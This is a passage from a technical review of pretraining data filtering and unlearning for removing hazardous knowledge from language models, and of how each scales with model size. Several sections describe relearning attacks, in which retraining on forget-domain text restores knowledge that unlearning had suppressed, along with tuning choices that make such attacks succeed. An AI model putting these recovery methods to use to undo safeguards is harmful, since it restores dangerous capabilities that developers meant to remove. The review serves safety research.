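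MacKenzie and Spinardi's 1995 argument about tacit knowledge concerns the step from a paper design to a working weapon, so the Livermore result doesn't refute it. Such knowledge, like a chess master's ability to judge a position, comes from practice and is hard to convey in documents. In the football research, Schneider and colleagues found that experts who played football scored no higher on a quiz about its rules and famous events than experts who didn't play. Knowing how to play is a separate skill, which the quiz didn't measure. A multiple-choice test such as WMDP has the same limitation when researchers use it to judge whether a model could help with practical work.

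Filtering training data can't remove a skill that nobody wrote down, but some practical skill is recorded in text. Programmers publish enormous numbers of their mistakes and corrections, so a model trained on unfiltered text can learn a good deal of what a human programmer learns on the job. Filtering out that text could prevent the model from learning it.

### What carries over to language models

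The lesson most likely to apply to AI models is that much of what looks like reasoning in experts is specialised knowledge. A chess master who seems to think further ahead is mostly recognising which moves are worth considering. A filtered model that reasons well may still lack this recognition, and may need many more steps than an unfiltered model to reach the same answer.

The sizes of these effects don't carry over to AI models, because people differ much less in ability than successive generations of models do. The share of variance that ability explains depends on how much the people in a study differ. Practice and working memory were almost unrelated among Meinz and Hambrick's pianists, so their contributions to the variance can be treated as separate. With the total variance set at 100, practice contributed 45, working memory 7.4 and everything else 47.6. If the pianists had differed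 three times as much in working memory, and each extra unit of it had still helped by the same amount, working memory would have contributed nine times as much, or 66.6, because variance grows with the square of the spread. Working memory would then have explained 42% of the new total, and practice only 28%.

This is a hypothetical extension of a real result, and nobody knows whether the benefit of ability stays constant so far outside the human range. But it shows how reasoning could have a strong effect across generations of models even though aptitude has a weak effect among schoolchildren.

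People also learn slowly. When Schneider and Körkel retested the children in their study after a year, the novices knew no more about football on average, though nobody had tried to teach them. A model can take in a long document within a single conversation. Human novices who had to answer without studying are therefore a fair comparison for a filtered model working from memory, but a poor one for a model that has documents or that an attacker has retrained.

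Unlike a person, a model can also attempt the same problem thousands of times, starting fresh each time. The children had one chance to retell the story, so their scores are weak evidence of what a novice could achieve with unlimited retries.

Filtered models also differ from human novices in what they do know. A child who knows little about baseball may also know little about other sports, whereas a filtered model has read about almost everything outside the forget domain. In that respect it is closer to the Livermore physicists, whose training covered most of the science surrounding the secret.

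Finally, none of the human studies could assign knowledge at random. Recht and Leslie had to find children who already knew baseball, and the groups differed in other ways. Of the 16 good readers who knew little about baseball, 13 were girls, compared with 4 of the 16 poor readers who knew a lot. Interest or habits of attention might account for part of the difference that Recht and Leslie attributed to knowledge. Developers can avoid this problem by training matched pairs of models at several sizes.

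## Models trained without the knowledge, compared across size

Rathi and Radford trained matched models at six sizes, from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. At each size, they compared an unfiltered model with three filtered ones. The three filters drop medical documents, mask medical tokens, or replace those tokens with placeholders. By their measures, filtering works better as models grow, but the filtered models also get better at medicine.

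### Removing medicine at six sizes

A filtering experiment needs unfiltered models that have learned the subject. Rathi and Radford trained their models on educational web pages because even their 1.8-billion-parameter models did poorly on the relevant tests after training on ordinary web text.

Rathi and Radford's document classifier flagged 18% of the documents as medical, but only about half of the tokens in those documents were medical. Dropping whole documents therefore discards a lot of harmless text and still leaves medical sentences scattered through the remaining documents. Token filtering avoids much of this. They compared the two methods on 521-million-parameter models, filtering between 3% and 50% of all tokens. When both methods did the same damage to the models' knowledge of medicine, token filtering did less damage to their knowledge of biology.

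Masking leaves the medical words visible, so a model may still learn something about them from how other text refers to them, whereas placeholders hide the words completely.

The researchers measured loss at every model size on three sets of articles: PubMed for medicine, bioRxiv for biology, and arXiv and PhilPapers for everything else. They tested only the largest models on exam questions. The filtered models scored around chance on two sets of questions, one from Indian medical entrance exams and the other from the American medical licensing exam.

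The largest models also answered health questions that people commonly type into search engines, and Claude Sonnet 4, one of Anthropic's models, graded the answers. Token filtering made the answers roughly ten times less correct, while document filtering had a milder effect. When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, the model trained with placeholders replied that a cold is a lack of heat, usually below 10°C. It had kept the everyday meaning of "cold" and based its answer on that.

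### Calculating the slowdown

A difference in loss is hard to interpret, so Rathi and Radford convert it into a compute slowdown. They plot loss against training compute for the unfiltered models, on logarithmic scales, and read off how much compute an unfiltered model would need to match a given filtered model's loss.

Suppose that the loss of unfiltered models on medical text falls as A·C^(−a), where C is training computation, and that the loss of filtered models falls as B·C^(−b). Rathi and Radford found that b is smaller than a, which means that filtered models improve more slowly at medicine. A filtered model trained with computation C matches an unfiltered one trained with a smaller amount, C′, when

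A·C′^(−a) = B·C^(−b)

Solving for C′ and dividing C by it gives

slowdown = C / C′ = (B/A)^(1/a) · C^(1 − b/a)

Because b is smaller than a, the exponent 1 − b/a is positive, so the slowdown grows with computation. If b equalled a, filtering would slow models by the same factor at every size.

For example, suppose a is 0.10, b is 0.05, and both kinds of model have a loss of 4 at one unit of computation. The slowdown is then the square root of C. All the numbers in this table are invented.

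| Training computation | Loss, unfiltered | Loss, filtered | Computation an unfiltered model needs to match the filtered one | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 1 | 1× |
| 100 | 2.52 | 3.18 | 10 | 10× |
| 10,000 | 1.59 | 2.52 | 100 | 100× |
| 1,000,000 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1,000 | 1,000× |

The slowdown rises a thousandfold, but the filtered model's loss on medical text halves. With a million units of computation, the filtered model predicts medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a thousand units, but it has learned far more medicine than any of the smaller filtered models. The matching computation in the fourth column is a better measure than the slowdown of how much medicine a filtered model has learned, and it keeps rising as long as b is above zero.

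Rathi and Radford increased the training text roughly in proportion to model size, so computation grew with about the square of the number of parameters. The slowdown of about 30 for document filtering therefore corresponds to a model about 5.5 times smaller. Their largest document-filtered model predicted medical articles about as well as an unfiltered model with 330 million parameters.

The slowdown of over 7,000 with placeholders corresponds to an unfiltered model of about 22 million parameters, which is smaller than any model in the series. The figure therefore seems to rely on extending the unfiltered models' trend line below those sizes, so its exact value is less certain than the slowdown of 30. The two power laws also can't hold at ever larger scales, because no model can predict text perfectly and real losses level off above zero.

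### Other subjects and larger models

In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) later found the same trend outside medicine, in models that read protein sequences instead of text. They left viral proteins out of the training data and trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. They trained every model on about 315 billion tokens, so only the size of the network changed, whereas Rathi and Radford enlarged the network and the training text together.

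In one test, models rank the effects of mutations, and their score is the correlation between their rankings and laboratory measurements. From the smallest model size to the largest, the score on viral proteins rose by 0.196 for the unfiltered models and by 0.071 for the filtered ones. The gap therefore widened with size, but the filtered models still improved about 36% as much as the unfiltered ones without seeing a viral protein in training. On other proteins, both scores rose by about 0.23.

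The effect of filtering varied a lot between virus families, which these averages don't show. In the largest model, one family accounted for about 77.5% of the drop in language-modelling performance on viral proteins, and for some other families filtering made almost no difference to the mutation scores. A developer who looked only at the average could think a filter covered a whole subject when it worked well on only one part.

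Roland and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, trained language models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. They mainly tested a way of keeping each sensitive capability in its own module, and used data filtering as a comparison. According to Maiwald and colleagues, the results show the same trend as Rathi and Radford's and extend it to models almost three times as large.

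### Why the gap widens

*General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (Marosi and Antal, 2026) offers an explanation for the trend. Its main experiment used models that read records of chess games and predict the next move. When a player's king is under attack, or "in check", the player must respond. Marosi and Antal let the models read every move but removed some or all of the training signal for replies to check, much as Rathi and Radford masked medical tokens. They then compared models with the same "background loss", meaning models that were equally good at predicting all the other moves.

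They measured the odds that a model gives to legal escapes over moves that leave the king in danger. If f is the share of the training signal that the model keeps, the odds follow

odds(f) = f · odds(1) + (1 − f) · odds(0)

where odds(1) belongs to a model that kept the whole signal and odds(0) to one that kept none. The model that kept none still learns something, because the rest of each game shows how pieces attack and what endangers a king. At a background loss of 2.8, its odds were about 13% of those of the fully trained model. At a background loss of 1.85, when both models had become much better at chess in general, they were about 1.4%.

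So a model keeps learning the missing skill from the rest of its training data, but more slowly than it would from examples of the skill itself. In relative terms, a model without those examples falls further behind as it advances. Network size made little difference once Marosi and Antal held background loss constant. Keeping 10% of the signal delayed the skill by 0.29 to 0.49 units of background loss, and making the network ten times larger changed this delay by at most 0.03. On this account, larger filtered models fall further behind mainly because they get further in training, not because they are larger.

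Marosi and Antal also trained models only on games in which no check occurs, and the larger models handled check better than the smaller ones. The test used pairs of positions and compared the same two moves in both. One move was legal only in the first position and the other only in the second, so a model that ignored the board would never get both right. The model with 9.7 million parameters preferred the legal move in both positions for 65% of the pairs, and the one with 163 million did so for 78%. Fully trained models did so for 93% to 97%.

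Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing a model rederive a missing rule, and the larger model did it better. But chess is an unusually favourable case, because the danger to a king follows from how the other pieces move. In text strings that describe molecules, a certain digit marks where a ring of atoms closes. A model that had never had to predict this digit gave it a probability of 0.0004 where it belonged. In the terms used earlier, the chess rule is largely derivable, while the digit looks more like a contingent convention.

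The largest models in Marosi and Antal's study had 7 billion parameters. They filtered the training text of one to leave only 3% of the usual amount of material on the programming language Rust. That model predicted Rust terms with 52% accuracy, compared with 76% for an otherwise identical unfiltered model. When the two models wrote short Rust functions, 18% of the filtered model's attempts compiled, compared with 45% of the unfiltered model's. That 27-point difference is close to a real protective gap because it measures success at a task rather than answers to questions. However, it comes from one pair of models at one size, and a program that compiles may still be wrong.

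### Two studies at a single size

Two other filtering studies tested knowledge closer to the dangerous kind than the medical experiment did, but they also relied on a proxy, the WMDP questions. O'Brien and colleagues trained their 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens with a larger share of instructive and specialised material. They trained only until the unfiltered model scored about 50% on the biology part of WMDP, and used the rest of their computing budget for filtering experiments.

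O'Brien and colleagues' stricter filter removed about 9% of the documents from the final stage of training, in addition to its cuts to the main stage. A milder version passed suspect documents in the final stage to a classifier, which kept the harmless ones and so reduced the share removed there to about 5%. The classifier used less than 1% of the computation spent on training. The filtered models scored close to random on the biothreat proxy questions, and the researchers saw no damage to unrelated abilities.

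Chen and colleagues at Anthropic achieved much less. Their model's score on harmful questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing gives 25%. They describe the model's size only as "medium". The small drop may be due as much to the filter as to the model. Chen and colleagues tried several classifiers, including one that was best at sorting artificial test documents. When they added that classifier as a second filtering step, the trained model scored slightly higher on the harmful questions than with no filtering.

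These two studies cannot show whether the gap between filtered and unfiltered models changes with size. Measuring that requires at least four models, one filtered and one unfiltered at each of two sizes, with the same source of text, filter and test. Each study compared filtered and unfiltered models at only one size, and the studies differ in almost everything else.

The experiments also differed in how far filtering could lower the score. Anthropic's unfiltered model scored 8.7 points above chance, so a perfect filter could have lowered its score by only 8.7 points. O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model scored about 25 points above chance, although clues in the wording of the answers explain some of that. A larger fall in their experiment therefore doesn't show that filtering works better on larger models. Testing a single model size also can't show whether the protective gap is on the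 rising or falling side of the hump described earlier.

Reports on commercial models don't supply the missing evidence. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that these reports often omit how much data the developer filtered and how much computation that took. It lists how data curation scales across model sizes as an open question.

### Text that slips through the filter

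Rathi and Radford's best token classifier disagreed with their reference labels 11% of the time. To test how much such errors matter, they flipped some of its labels at random and trained models of up to 521 million parameters using the altered labels. A small increase in errors sharply reduced the slowdown from filtering, and further increases had progressively less effect. Filtering was also about ten times less effective when they started it 40% of the way through training.

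Marosi and Antal's formula suggests how a leak would affect a filter's effectiveness as models advance. With their chess values, the odds for a completely filtered model fall from 13% to 1.4% of a fully trained model's odds. If the filter let 3% of the relevant examples through, they would fall from 16% to 4.4% over the same range. As the model advanced further, its odds would settle near 3%, while those of the completely filtered model would keep falling. A leaky filter would therefore stop becoming more effective at some point, even if nothing else went wrong. The formula fitted chess and one set of geographical facts without adjustment but was less accurate for the other skills Marosi and Antal tried, so these figures are only a guide.

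The formula also treats a leaked example like any other. But the text that a filter misses may be mostly passing mentions, garbled copies and fragments, and a large model might learn more from these than a small one does. The best evidence on this comes from a study with a different purpose. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) tested quality filters, which developers use to discard text that looks repetitive or uninformative. They trained models from 15 million to 7 billion parameters on samples of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

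Mohri and colleagues compared raw text with five filtered versions of it, using their smallest sample of about 670 million tokens. The 15-million-parameter model did better when trained on most of the filtered versions than on the raw text. Models with at least 330 million parameters did better on the raw text than on any filtered version after enough training. The researchers then added documents with their words in random order. These harmed the smallest model, but a 330-million-parameter model eventually did better with them than without, except when they outnumbered the normal documents eight to one. A scrambled sentence about the capital of France still contains both "France" and "Paris", and a large enough model can apparently use that.

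This makes it more plausible that leaks matter more in larger models. But Mohri and colleagues measured how well models predict text in general, which is weak evidence of whether a model can assemble a rare body of knowledge from fragments. The benefits also appeared only after extensive training on a small sample, often with many passes over the same text. For all of Common Crawl, they project that raw text would work better at around 10^30 arithmetic operations, about 2,000 times the estimate they cite for the largest training runs.

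The aims also differ. A quality filter fails if the text it discards would have made the model better, but a topic filter is meant to discard text that would have made the model better at that topic. A finding that the discarded text is useful therefore doesn't count against a topic filter. Mohri and colleagues' results do suggest that a filter good enough for a small model may leave too much text on the topic in the training data for a large one.

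### Reasoning, recall and distance from the frontier

Like Rathi and Radford's experiment, the newer series don't vary how well a model reasons, and the protein and chess models don't write out reasoning. The results describe what a model can produce in the next few tokens. The slowdown on that measure could grow even if the filter matters less and less to a model that reasons before answering.

The measures also favour recall over reasoning. The next word in a medical article is often the name of a drug or a number from a trial. A model might be able to work out a sensible treatment over ten pages of reasoning and still predict such words badly. The licensing-exam questions are a better test because they describe a patient and some reward reasoning, but a model that must answer with a single letter has little opportunity to reason.

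Training a 1.8-billion-parameter model by the standard recipe takes roughly 4 × 10^20 operations. Mohri and colleagues cite an estimate of 5 × 10^26 for the largest runs, which is more than a million times greater. In the invented example above, a millionfold increase in computation multiplies the slowdown by a thousand, but the computation an unfiltered model needs to match the filtered one also grows a thousandfold. Even if the trend continued to the scale of the largest runs, a filtered model trained at that scale would know far more medicine than any filtered model that Rathi and Radford trained.

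It is unknown whether this trend continues in larger models. Rathi and Radford call for experiments beyond 7 billion parameters and acknowledge that the trend could reverse. *DETER* (2026), which used the same medical stand-in with models of up to about a billion parameters, does not claim that its scaling trends extend to larger models, other subjects or truly hazardous capabilities. To measure the protective gap for a dangerous task, researchers need a filtered and an unfiltered model large enough for the unfiltered one to succeed, and none of these studies included such a pair.

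## Whether larger networks allow more precise removal

Unlearning has to separate one subject from the rest of a trained network, where each weight usually contributes to predictions on many subjects. More weights could make this easier or harder, depending on how training organises them.

### Two hypotheses about spare capacity

A small network has to use the same weights for many subjects. An unlearning method that changes those weights to spoil the network's answers about viruses may also spoil its answers about nutrition. The separability hypothesis is that a larger network has room to store the two subjects more separately, so a developer might be able to remove one with less damage to the other.

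The redundancy hypothesis is that a larger network uses its extra capacity to store the same fact several times and to link it to more of the other facts it stores. It might store a drug's effect once under the drug's name and again under the disease it treats. Suppose a network stores a fact five times, and an unlearning method has a 90% chance of disabling each copy, independently of the others. The method then has only a 59% chance of disabling all five.

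Both hypotheses could be true. Removing a fact from a larger network could be harder and still cause less collateral damage. Any test therefore needs one score for how much of the forget domain remains and another for the damage to everything else.

### Early results on size and forgetting

Jang, Yoon and colleagues reported an early result in favour of larger networks in *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022). They applied gradient ascent to models with 125 million, 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion parameters. This method reverses ordinary training by adjusting the weights to make a chosen passage less probable. They counted a passage as forgotten once the model reproduced it no better than text it had not been trained on.

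In the larger models, this removal did little or no harm to general performance, and some scores rose. On one language test the best gains were about 8 to 10 points at all three sizes, which suggests that such scores are a noisy measure of unintended damage. Each target was a passage of 200 tokens, far narrower than a field of knowledge, and erasing many at once did substantial damage.

In the same year, Ramasesh and colleagues published *Effect of model and pretraining scale on catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of old skills when a network trains on something new. According to *The impact of model size on catastrophic forgetting in Online Continual Learning* (2024), Ramasesh's team found that large pretrained networks resist forgetting better than networks trained from scratch, and that this resistance grows with the size of the network and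 of its pretraining data. Unlearning is also further training, so the resistance should protect the retain domain, but it might protect the forget domain just as well.

Other results conflict on whether size helps. The same 2024 summary cites an experiment on language models of 1 to 7 billion parameters in which the larger ones forgot more. *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) describes another experiment in which longer training eliminated the benefit of size, and its own results suggest that the effect of size depends on how much a network changes its internal features as it learns. *CapTrack* (2026) found no consistent relation between the size of language models and the abilities they lose when developers fine-tune them for other purposes.

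### Networks with room to spare

A network is overparameterized when it has more parameters than it needs to fit its training data. Alon and Dar (2025), in *How Does Overparameterization Affect Machine Unlearning of Deep Neural Networks?*, varied the width of image classifiers, using 21 widths for most designs. They counted a network as overparameterized if it misclassified less than 0.1% of its training images. They tuned five unlearning methods separately at each width, which makes the comparison fairer because settings that suit one width may not suit another. The overparameterized networks usually achieved a better balance between forgetting the chosen images and classifying new ones correctly.

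To find out why, Alon and Dar compared each network's classifications before and after unlearning, both close to the forgotten images and further away. As the separability hypothesis predicts, overparameterized networks usually came closer to the ideal of changing their classifications only near those images. However, one method that never used the images it was meant to remove failed to remove the labels that overparameterized networks had memorised for them. Some narrow networks also already protected the privacy of their training images well, because they had not memorised them.

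These networks had to forget at most 1,000 images. They also fitted their training data almost perfectly, whereas a large language model is trained on most of its text only a few times and still predicts much of it badly. Even with billions of parameters, such a model may therefore not be overparameterized in this sense, and the result may not apply to it.

Spare capacity also makes it harder to define success, as Block, Mokhtari and Shakkottai (2025), in *Machine Unlearning under Overparameterization*, point out. Take an invented network with two weights that predicts

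w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

A linear model with weights w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 2 has learned to output 1 for the input (1, 0), which the developer wants to keep, and 3 for the input (1, 1), which the developer wants to remove. Keeping the first output requires w₁ to stay at 1 but leaves w₂ free, so the developer can change w₂ to remove the second output without affecting the first.

But the network already fits the retained example perfectly, so training it further on that example changes nothing, and a perfect fit doesn't show that the network has forgotten the other example. Block and colleagues therefore define the goal as the simplest network that fits the retained data, which here has w₂ = 0. They search for it using only changes that, to a first approximation, don't alter the network's predictions on the retained data.

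### Language models of several sizes

In language models, larger size seems to reduce collateral damage more reliably than it improves forgetting. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) fine-tuned models of several sizes on a set of texts and then made them unlearn some of those texts. Before unlearning, larger size improved word-for-word reproduction of the texts more than it improved answers to paraphrased questions. The paper's estimated growth rates imply that a model ten times larger would score about 1.9 times as high on exact reproduction and 1.3 times as high on paraphrased questions. After unlearning, models of all sizes had forgotten to a similar degree, but the larger ones kept more of their general ability.

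Two other studies found that forgetting was harder in larger models. *Reinforcement Unlearning via Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) tested models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. Unwanted information was harder to remove from the larger ones, while models of every size kept their general abilities. *Before Forgetting, Learn to Remember* (2026) compared two models that read images as well as text. Unlearning a person's identity worked less well in the 13-billion-parameter model than in the 7-billion-parameter one, but it did less harm to the larger model's general abilities.

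*Before Forgetting, Learn to Remember* attributes the difference to redundancy. That is plausible, but the larger model may instead have memorised the material more thoroughly before unlearning began. *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* (2025) offers better evidence because it tested the same facts both as questions and as biographical text. As models grew, gradient ascent suppressed the answers to questions more effectively but preserved more of the biographies, so a test using only questions would have suggested that larger models forget better.

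In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) used two common methods to make a model of about a billion parameters unlearn a single Wikipedia article. The model lost facts that also appear in related articles about as fast as facts found only in that article, which shows how entangled knowledge can be in a model of that size.

Ghosal and colleagues then trained a network with 8,000 extra neurons in each layer. Each article switches on its own random 100, along with 500 that all articles share. The shared neurons receive conflicting updates from every other article, so a fact found in only one article is learned first by that article's own neurons. Once those neurons predict the fact, training does little to store it in the shared ones. Switching off an article's own neurons removed its unique facts and left the shared facts almost unchanged. The extra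 neurons therefore helped with removal once the training method assigned them to articles, but the experiment covered only one size.

### Selective Gradient Masking

Shilov and colleagues' method, Selective Gradient Masking, also decides during training where a subject will go. It works as follows:

1. Reserve a small part of every layer for the forget domain. In the Wikipedia experiment this was 64 of 4,096 neurons and one of 32 attention heads, the components that carry information between words.
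2. Sort the training text into text labelled as biology, text labelled as something else, and unlabelled text.
3. For text labelled as biology, run the whole network and calculate how each weight should change, then cancel every change outside the reserved part.
4. For text labelled as something else, switch the reserved part off, so that the network learns to predict this text without it.
5. For unlabelled text, train the whole network in the usual way.
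6. After training, set the reserved weights to zero.

In the fifth step, biology text that nobody labelled can change any weight, but the reserved part already responds to biology by then, so it should receive much of the update. Shilov and colleagues call this absorption and tested it on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the forget domain. Even with the masking turned off, Spanish text changed the reserved weights far more than English text did. *Gradient Routing*, which describes the parent method, similarly reports that an attempt to localise a single word also affected related words such as "Arizona" and "Sacramento".

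Shilov and colleagues then hid the labels of some Spanish text and measured leakage, the share of the text's effect that reached the rest of the network. In one run, a network read 144 million tokens of unlabelled Spanish. After deletion, it predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary network that had read only 965,000 tokens of it, so the leakage was about 0.7%. Leakage from a data filter is 100% by definition, because the network learns normally from any text the filter misses.

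Shilov and colleagues found that leakage fell consistently as networks grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. In the largest network, it stayed between 0.5% and 2% even when up to 40% of the Spanish was unlabelled. The reserved part didn't grow with the network, so a larger reserve can't explain the improvement. However, they also used more training text for larger networks, so the trend may not be due to size alone. The networks were tiny, and Spanish is much easier to separate from English than dangerous biology is from ordinary biology.

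When the data had real labelling errors, the method removed more biology knowledge from the 254-million-parameter Wikipedia model than data filtering did at any given level of general ability. It needed about 5% or 6% more computation than ordinary training to reach the same general ability.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* develops the same idea in larger models, with a separate module for each subject. When half of the training text had no label, deleting the modules brought an 800-million-parameter model's score on the removed subjects down to 0.60, compared with 0.85 for data filtering. The score is roughly the inverse of the compute slowdown, so a lower score means more thorough removal. With complete labels, the project's web page gives these scores by size:

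| Parameters | Data filtering | Module deletion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 0.665 | 0.704 | 0.039 |
| 100 million | 0.581 | 0.599 | 0.018 |
| 200 million | 0.540 | 0.567 | 0.027 |
| 400 million | 0.500 | 0.517 | 0.017 |
| 800 million | 0.491 | 0.494 | 0.003 |
| 2 billion | 0.427 | 0.434 | 0.007 |
| 5 billion | 0.419 | 0.420 | 0.001 |

Both methods score lower as models grow, but this is weak evidence about separability, because a filtered model never had the knowledge and so has nothing to separate. The last column is more informative. It shows how much more of the subject survives when a developer deletes a module than when the model never read about the subject. This difference nearly disappears in the larger models, which supports the separability hypothesis for networks divided into modules during training. The evidence is still thin, because the differences are small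 and the two largest sizes had one run each. As in Rathi and Radford's experiment, the larger models are still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms.

### The same network, better organised

A network can become easier to edit without growing. In a phenomenon called grokking, a network fits its training data early but does poorly on new data, and improves sharply only after much longer training. Liang and Li (2025), in *Grokked Models Are Better Unlearners*, saved the same image classifier before and after this change and applied the same unlearning methods to both versions. In one test, the classifier had to forget 15% of the images in two of its ten categories. With a method called SCRUB, its accuracy afterwards was:

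| | Before grokking | After grokking |
|---|---|---|
| New images | 73.1% | 81.9% |
| Retained training images | 78.5% | 89.7% |
| Forgotten training images | 85.4% | 79.5% |

A network that was never trained on the forgotten images should classify them roughly as well as new ones. The grokked version's scores on the two sets were within about 2 points of each other, but the earlier version scored 12 points higher on the forgotten images, so it presumably retained information about many of them.

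Liang and Li also compared the weight changes that the forgotten and retained images call for. On a scale where 1 means identical directions, the similarity was 0.999 before grokking and 0.426 after it. Before grokking, almost any change aimed at the forgotten images would also affect the retained ones. Their explanation is that grokking divides the network into modules. If an example uses each module with probability p, and two examples that use the same module call for changes with similarity ρ, the expected similarity is

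p × ρ

With ρ close to 1, the measured values suggest that each example uses nearly all of the modules before grokking and about half of them after.

This is good evidence that organization matters, since both versions have the same number of parameters. But organization may not be the only cause, because the grokked version had also trained for much longer and was more accurate before the removal. Even after grokking, removal wasn't always precise. In a simpler classifier, SCRUB left accuracy on the retained images at only 27%.

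The evidence from language models is weaker. Phi-1.5, a small language model, didn't grok as a whole, so Liang and Li compared examples it had learned early in fine-tuning with examples it learned later. After gradient ascent on 50 examples, a measure of how easily an attacker could extract them fell from 0.60 to 0.34 for the early ones, but only to 0.52 for the late ones. Liang and Li call the early examples "locally grokked", but the term fits poorly because grokking means that generalization comes late. The early examples may instead have been easier to learn and to forget.

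### Clean removal and lasting removal

Researchers have shown that larger networks make removal more precise only under certain conditions. The evidence is good for image classifiers that fit their training data perfectly, and promising for language models trained to keep each subject in its own part of the network. For unlearning in ordinary language models, most of the evidence suggests that larger networks suffer less collateral damage, and some suggests that complete forgetting gets harder as networks grow.

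Precise removal may also be easy to reverse. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* tested both module deletion and an unlearning method called MaxEnt on 800-million-parameter models. By the same score, MaxEnt at first seemed to remove more, leaving 0.46 compared with 0.54 for module deletion. After brief retraining on about half a million tokens from each removed subject, the MaxEnt models rose to 0.91, while the models without the modules rose only to 0.63.

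A method that does little collateral damage may have removed very little knowledge, since a small change to a network's outputs may leave the stored knowledge in place. Data filtering avoids this problem, but a model may still be able to produce the filtered facts. When Ghosal and colleagues retrained their Wikipedia model without certain articles, it still predicted some facts that had appeared only in those articles, apparently by inferring them from the rest.

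## How much retraining restores removed knowledge, by model size and generation

Researchers test whether removal lasts with a relearning test, in which they train the model further on text from the domain it was made to forget. Some measure how much text the model needs to match one that never lost the knowledge, while others fix the amount of text and measure how far the model's score recovers. OpenAI ran a worst-case version of this test on its open-weight gpt-oss models before releasing them.

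### Why fast recovery suggests hidden knowledge

In one experiment in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), unlearning lowered the score of Yi-6B, a six-billion-parameter model, from 78.9 to 0. Jailbreaks, other prompting attacks and information supplied in the prompt recovered none of the knowledge, so a tester who only asked questions would have concluded that it was gone. Retraining then raised the score to 78.2.

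Recovery after retraining is hard to interpret if the retraining text contains the answers, because the model may have relearned them. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, avoid this problem with a test that Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger devised in 2024. They split the forget domain into two sets of facts that share as little information as possible. After unlearning both sets, they retrain the model on the larger set, with 80% of the facts, and test it on the other 20%. If the model can answer again, those facts almost certainly survived in its weights, since the retraining text didn't supply them. Deeb and Roger found recovery rates above 88% for leading unlearning methods.

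Most comparisons across model size use the simpler design, which relies mainly on the speed of recovery to judge whether knowledge remained in the weights. Fast recovery alone doesn't prove that it did, because even a filtered model, which already knows the language and the neighbouring sciences, learns the missing subject faster than a new network would. But if an unlearned model recovers on much less text than a filtered model of the same size, the most likely explanation is that unlearning left some of the knowledge in the weights.

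A poorly run attack can also make a weak removal method look durable. In *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (2025), scores on the biology part of WMDP barely recovered when the researchers used a tenth of their earlier learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. To avoid this problem, Rathi and Radford chose for each model the learning rate that restored its performance in the fewest steps.

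### Removing medicine, then putting it back

Rathi and Radford retrained their models on medical research articles until each predicted medical text as well as the unfiltered model of the same size. They compared their three kinds of filtering with RMU, the unlearning method that scrambles a network's internal representations of the subject to be forgotten. For RMU, they used medical articles as the text to forget and Project Gutenberg books as the text to retain.

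Under every removal method, larger models needed a smaller share of their pretraining computation to return to the baseline. This share fell most steeply with model size for RMU. At 1.8 billion parameters, undoing document filtering took 1.5 times as many tokens as undoing RMU, undoing token masking took 3 times as many, and undoing the replacement of medical tokens with placeholders took 13 times as many.

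Before retraining, the RMU models were much worse at predicting medical text than the filtered ones, so RMU would have looked like the most thorough method in a test without retraining. During retraining, the RMU models' loss fell steeply almost at once, while the filtered models improved gradually. This is what one would expect if RMU had blocked access to knowledge that was still in the network.

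At the largest model size, the compute slowdown from filtering with placeholders was more than 200 times the slowdown from dropping documents, but undoing the placeholder filter took only about nine times as much text as undoing document removal. Most of the difference between the two filters therefore disappears once an attacker has medical articles to train on.

In Rathi and Radford's experiment, document filtering was only slightly harder to undo than the unlearning method RMU, a smaller advantage than other experiments have found. In Shilov and colleagues' 254-million-parameter model, for example, undoing data filtering took about seven times as much text as undoing RMU. Rathi and Radford's filter left many medical sentences in the training data, which may explain why it did so little better than RMU. The advantage of filtering over unlearning probably depends a good deal on how much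 the filter misses.

### A smaller share can still mean more text

The falling share is consistent with Rathi and Radford's other finding, that filtering slows larger models more. The slowdown is measured before the filtered model gets any medical text, while the retraining test measures how quickly it learns once it has that text. A large filtered model can therefore be further behind its unfiltered counterpart than a small one is and still catch up quickly.

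The share also depends on how much text the model read in pretraining. Rathi and Radford increased this roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, so their largest model read about 30 times as much as their smallest. If N is the number of parameters and the share needed for recovery falls as N^(−k), then

retraining tokens grow as N^(1 − k)

retraining computation grows as N^(2 − k)

The second exponent is larger because each token takes more computation to process in a larger network. If k were 0.5, the share for the largest model would be about a fifth of the share for the smallest, but the attacker would need more than five times as many tokens and about 160 times as much computation. The number of tokens would fall only if k were above 1, which would require the share to fall more than thirtyfold. A falling share therefore doesn't by itself show that larger models take fewer tokens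 or less computation to attack.

It shows that an attacker who starts from a larger model saves a larger share of the cost of training an equivalent model from scratch.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* fixed the number of tokens instead. The researchers retrained models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters on the same 512 passages from each removed subject, about half a million tokens. Larger filtered models recovered less of the removed knowledge, and the largest recovered little. The researchers expected this because the sample's share of pretraining is a hundred times smaller for the largest model than for the smallest. They say the test represents an attacker with limited resources, and they expect even filtered models to recover partly when the attacker has much more text or computation.

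### How far 300 million tokens go

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues used a far larger sample but only one model size. Their filtered models still lagged behind the unfiltered one after 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens of retraining.

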